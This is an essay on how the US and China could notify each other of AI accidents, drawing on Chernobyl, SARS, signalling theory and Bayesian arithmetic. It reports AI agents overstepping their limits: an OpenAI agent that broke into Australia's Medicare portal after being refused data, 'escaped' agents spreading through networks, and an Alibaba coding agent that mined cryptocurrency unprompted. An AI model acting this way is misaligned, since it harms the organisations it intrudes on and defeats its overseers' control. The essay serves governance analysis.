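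Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. For example, Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. A call to Beijing about that would have been an accusation. But investigators often need days or weeks to find out who was behind an attack, and in the first hours a state operation, a crime and an escaped agent can look alike. An American official who saw Claude attacking a power company from an address in China could still report the address and the time, and ask whether Beijing knew of an accident.

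## Whether a warning would be sent and believed

Even with an agreed threshold, officials in the country where an accident began would have to decide to report it, and officials in the other country would have to decide whether to believe the report. Governments and companies have often failed to report accidents in time, and there are good theoretical reasons to worry that a rival would not believe a report.

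### The temptation to say nothing

Sending a warning immediately puts a government at a disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to the other country. The government admits that a company on its territory lost control of a dangerous system, and the other government can then demand compensation or impose sanctions. The warning may also expose a model that nobody outside the company knew about. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal, for instance, was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Beijing has another reason to be careful, because former American officials value AI safety talks for what they reveal to Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities, Chow reports.

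A government that stays silent about an accident is betting that it won't be found out. Suppose that admitting the accident does the government 10 units of harm, and that hiding it does 30 if the truth comes out and none if it doesn't. Silence then looks better as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. The real chance may often be higher, because AI agents leave traces in the networks they enter. But officials have to decide in the first few hours, when they don't know what the victims have found.

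### Chernobyl, SARS and the Medicare portal

| Case | Start | When those responsible knew | When they told outsiders | Delay after they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | Within hours | Evening of 28 April | Almost three days |
| SARS | 16 November 2002, first known case | By 27 January 2003 | 11 February 2003 | About two weeks |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days |

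After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet civil defence organisation wanted to warn people and evacuate them quickly, but the Communist Party and the KGB were more afraid for their own legitimacy. On 28 April, when radiation had already reached Sweden, the Politburo agreed to prepare a press announcement, according to a record published in translation by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* reports that the main television news in Moscow spent 14 seconds on the accident that evening.

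The Soviet government was also slow to admit the cause. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows that the Politburo knew by July 1986 that both the reactor's design and staff errors were at fault. In August, Soviet experts gave the IAEA a long and surprisingly open account of the accident, but it put most of the blame on the staff. More than a dozen other reactors of the same design were then in use. After an AI accident, a government could similarly report promptly that a model had escaped and blame a careless engineer, without disclosing a flaw in the model, even if thousands of companies were using it.

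SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about it on 11 February 2003, a day after the WHO had asked about rumours of deaths. Yanzhong Huang's *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) explains much of the delay. Chinese rules made an outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it. A top-secret expert report reached Guangdong's health bureau on 27 January, but for about three days nobody authorised to open it was available. Officials were especially keen to avoid alarm because the Lunar New Year holiday was starting and the Communist Party was handing power to a new leader.

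Even after February, the Chinese figures were far too low. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the ministry admitted. On 20 April the government raised its count of confirmed cases in the capital from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the mayor. By then travellers had carried the virus to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. China later built an online system for hospitals to report directly to the national authorities, but in the first weeks of Covid, officials in Wuhan wanted to screen the reports before anyone filed them.

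The warning took much longer in the Medicare case, even though no frightened Politburo or secrecy law was involved. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare portal. Information Age's timeline, based on documents released in the Australian parliament, begins at about 4 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026); it was still the 18th in California.

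OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The size of that review may explain why the company took up to 54 days to notice the incident, but the further 29 days it took to send an email are harder to excuse. In the email, OpenAI reported that it had found no evidence that patients' records had been accessed, so it had evidently done some checking first. But it could have sent a two-line alert in August and the findings later.

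The Australian government then added its own delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the security hole on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward.

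A promise to warn other countries might have shortened the Soviet delay, because the leadership knew what had happened and chose to wait. It would have done little about the weeks when OpenAI had not noticed its own agent, or the days when a Chinese report sat unopened. Shortening those delays would require better monitoring inside companies and staff with permission to open incoming reports.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies will report their own AI accidents. Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without instructions, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). But that accident was more embarrassing than dangerous, and Alibaba could disclose it without Beijing having to apologise to anyone.

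### How far a message should change the receiver's mind

An example with invented numbers can show how much a warning is worth once it arrives. Suppose American officials have found an intrusion from China and think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is an attack and a 40 per cent chance that it is an accident. They also think Beijing would report a real accident 80 per cent of the time and, if it were attacking, would send a false accident report 30 per cent of the time.

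Imagine 100 intrusions like this one. Sixty are attacks, and 18 of those come with a false warning. Forty are accidents, and 32 of those come with a true one. Of the 50 warnings, 18 are lies, so after receiving a warning the officials should put the probability of an attack at

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 0.36.

The message has lowered the probability of an attack from 60 to 36 per cent. That might stop a president who would retaliate only if an attack was more likely than not, though it is far from proof of innocence.

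If attackers send false warnings as often as honest governments send true ones, the calculation becomes 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32), which is 0.6. That is the probability the officials started with, so they learn nothing from the message.

| Real accidents that produce a warning | Attacks that produce a false warning | Probability of attack after a warning | Probability of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
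| 80% | 30% | 36% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 5% | 9% | 88% |

In the third row, attackers lie no more often than in the first, but a warning is worthless because honest governments so rarely send one. Reluctance to report accidents therefore also makes the warnings that are sent less believable.

The last column shows that once officials expect honest governments to call, silence makes an intrusion look *more* like an attack. In the first row, the probability rises to 84 per cent. Treating silence as evidence of an attack would be a serious mistake if the foreign company hadn't yet noticed that its agent had escaped, as OpenAI hadn't for weeks. Until both countries' companies are much better at spotting escaped agents, officials shouldn't read much into a missing message.

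The result also depends on the officials' initial estimate. During a standoff over Taiwan, the same officials might start at 90 per cent. The warning in the first row would then lower their estimate to 77 per cent, and the president in this example would still retaliate.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, showed that the receiver can rely only on vaguer messages as the two sides' interests diverge, and learns nothing if they diverge too far. An accident report is hard to make credible because an honest government and an attacker both want the other side to hold its fire. If the sender gives up nothing by reporting an accident, an attacker will copy whatever an honest government would write.

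Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how a signal can still work. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something from a degree if less able people find it harder to get. A signal that was equally hard for everyone to send would not separate the more able from the less able.

James Fearon applied the idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes actions that are expensive at the time, such as moving troops, from public commitments that would hurt a leader later if broken.

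In the invented Ohio case, Beijing's list of addresses and accounts matched the hospitals' logs. The match does not by itself prove that the warning was honest, since hackers would also know which accounts they had changed. The list is convincing mainly because a hacker who handed over a complete one would lose access once the technicians reset every account on it, while a company that wanted its agent stopped would lose nothing. If the prospect of losing access meant that attackers lied only 5 per cent of the time, the warning would lower the probability that the incident was an attack to 9 per cent, as in the table's last row.

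The technicians can't tell straight away whether the list is complete, though. An attacker could give up nine accounts and keep the tenth, and an honest engineer could overlook one. The technicians should reset the listed accounts and keep searching for others.

An invitation to question the lab's engineers would be another useful signal, because a cover story would be hard to maintain under detailed questioning by people who build similar systems. Even a false warning with nothing to support it would reveal to the victim the intrusion and its country of origin, so sending one should appeal mostly to attackers whom the victim has already noticed.

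Both governments have reason to remember false accounts of accidents. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and NASA said a weather research aircraft had probably strayed after its pilot had trouble with oxygen. Two days after that statement, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. Washington believes Beijing told a similar story about its balloon in 2023.

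### The dispute over distillation

The most damaging recent quarrel over honesty in AI is about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

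In their advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The next day China's commerce ministry said the accusation had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports a threat of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against the companies, along with an offer of professional talks on AI. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) attributes the phrase "unfounded accusations and smears" to China's foreign ministry.

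The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer a more specific charge Anthropic made a day later. Anthropic said some Chinese labs had routed users to Claude to capture the exchanges as training data. ChinaTechNews reports that some of those users came from China's armed forces and defence companies.

The advisory said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. An American official who accepts this thinks Beijing probably knew what its companies were doing and denied it, and will be slower to believe its next statement about a Chinese lab. CISA and the NSA, which both signed the advisory, would probably help assess any warning from China.

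A Chinese lab would have its own reasons to keep quiet if one of its agents escaped. American investigators would want the agent's logs and a description of the model, which might contain signs that the lab had trained it on Claude's answers. Xiao notes that Bessent has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. The lab could therefore be handing over evidence against itself.

Chinese officials have suspicions too. Xiao recalls that a national database of security flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. If Washington warned Beijing that a Claude agent was loose in Chinese networks, some officials would surely wonder whether someone had deliberately let it in. An unsigned paper on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy describes the general danger: "What is, in fact, a failure may be perceived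 as intent."

That paper calls trust essential for stability, but Sun Chenghao, who works at the same centre, told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism doesn't need it. The arithmetic partly supports Sun. American officials in the first row of the table think Beijing would lie about an attack 30 per cent of the time, so they hardly trust it, but the message still helps them. They need only believe that honest warnings are much more common than false ones. Some American critics would not accept even that. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes their view that Beijing has a long history of deception, in areas from military communication to arms control, and concedes that they may be right about its motives for talking. It adds that Chinese leaders have also paid more attention to AI risks as the technology has improved.

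### Starting with what is safe to share

Kyle Chan of Brookings has the most developed proposal for building up a record of honest messages. In a May 2026 interview, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), he suggested that the two countries share limited information about attempts to misuse AI, such as example prompts, patterns of behaviour and the kinds of people responsible. This sharing would accompany an emergency hotline and non-binding safety guidelines, and would not require "broad trust".

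China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan called the approach "selective sharing" at a Brookings event on 6 October. The two sides could begin by sharing limited information about incidents that worried them, including some already public, and "build this as we go along" rather than try to negotiate detailed disclosure rules at the start.

Starting with public incidents seems sensible because each government can check the other's account against what it already knows. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company as they did into Hugging Face, American officials could describe the break-in and Chinese officials could check whether the account left anything out. Exchanging these messages would also help the people on both sides develop a shared vocabulary before they needed it.

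Honesty is easy when little is at stake. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes how an enemy can behave like a friend for a long time and then lie once, when the stakes are high enough. A hundred accurate reports about fraud and phishing would therefore be weak evidence that a message sent on the eve of a war was true.

It is also hard to tell which information is harmless to share. A prompt that got a model to help with a cyberattack is useful to defenders, but it also shows others how to do the same. The two governments could describe the technique in general terms, though that would help defenders less.

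Experts disagree on whether each side should demand something in return. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants reciprocity in incident reporting and testing methods, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between government technical experts, without either side making concessions in return for the other's actions. The Brookings approach fits warnings better. If Beijing held back a report of an escaped agent because Washington owed it one, the agent would keep spreading. In routine exchanges, however, a government that gets nothing back will probably stop sharing.

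### Drills, blame and unofficial talks

Joint drills could test whether a warning reaches the right people and whether they know how to check it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews. A drill might well have revealed that such notices were not getting through. The two governments would not have to design such a drill from scratch. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws on a tabletop exercise that covered incident response and crisis management for military AI.

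A useful drill would include some false and incomplete warnings, so that officials learned to ask for details that a liar would struggle to provide. But each side would also learn how the other checks messages, which would help it lie more convincingly. Drills are also a poor test of whether officials would admit a real failure, because nobody in a drill has to admit one.

Protection from blame addresses that reluctance more directly. The two governments could agree that a notification is not an admission of legal liability, and that neither will use its contents to justify sanctions. Many American states have a roughly similar rule that prevents a patient's lawyers from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence of negligence.

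Accident reports are believable partly because they are embarrassing to make, so too much protection from blame would make them less convincing. To use invented numbers again, a promise of no blame might raise honest reporting from 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, but also make "it was an accident" a safer excuse, so that false warnings rose from 20 to 50 per cent of attacks. Washington would then receive more warnings, but if it started from the same 60 per cent suspicion of an attack, a warning would lower that only to 45 per cent, instead of 38.

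To solve this, the two governments should remove the burdens that fall mainly on honest senders and keep those that fall on liars. An engineer who reports an escape within hours should not fear prison, and the report should not become evidence in a distillation case. But the sending government should still have to hand over the full list of affected accounts, answer technical questions and accept a review afterwards. It should probably still pay for the damage, since a hospital that has lost its systems will expect compensation even if the warning was honest. Neither president could guarantee this protection alone, because Congress can pass sanctions and American victims can sue.

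Unofficial talks between experts are the cheapest of these remedies and have the longest record. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare the 2024 Geneva talks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Scholars and retired officials can say things that serving diplomats cannot. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier official talks, told ChinaTechNews that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach" does not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI.

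American officials are wary of these meetings and allege that China sends spies to them, ChinaTechNews reports. The allegation is plausible, and it is a reason not to discuss secrets at them. Xiao worries that researchers who attend in good faith will have trouble travelling or face political consequences at home, and suggests meeting online or in third countries. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of official talks. The US government issued its latest chip rule the month the AI Dialogue was due to meet.
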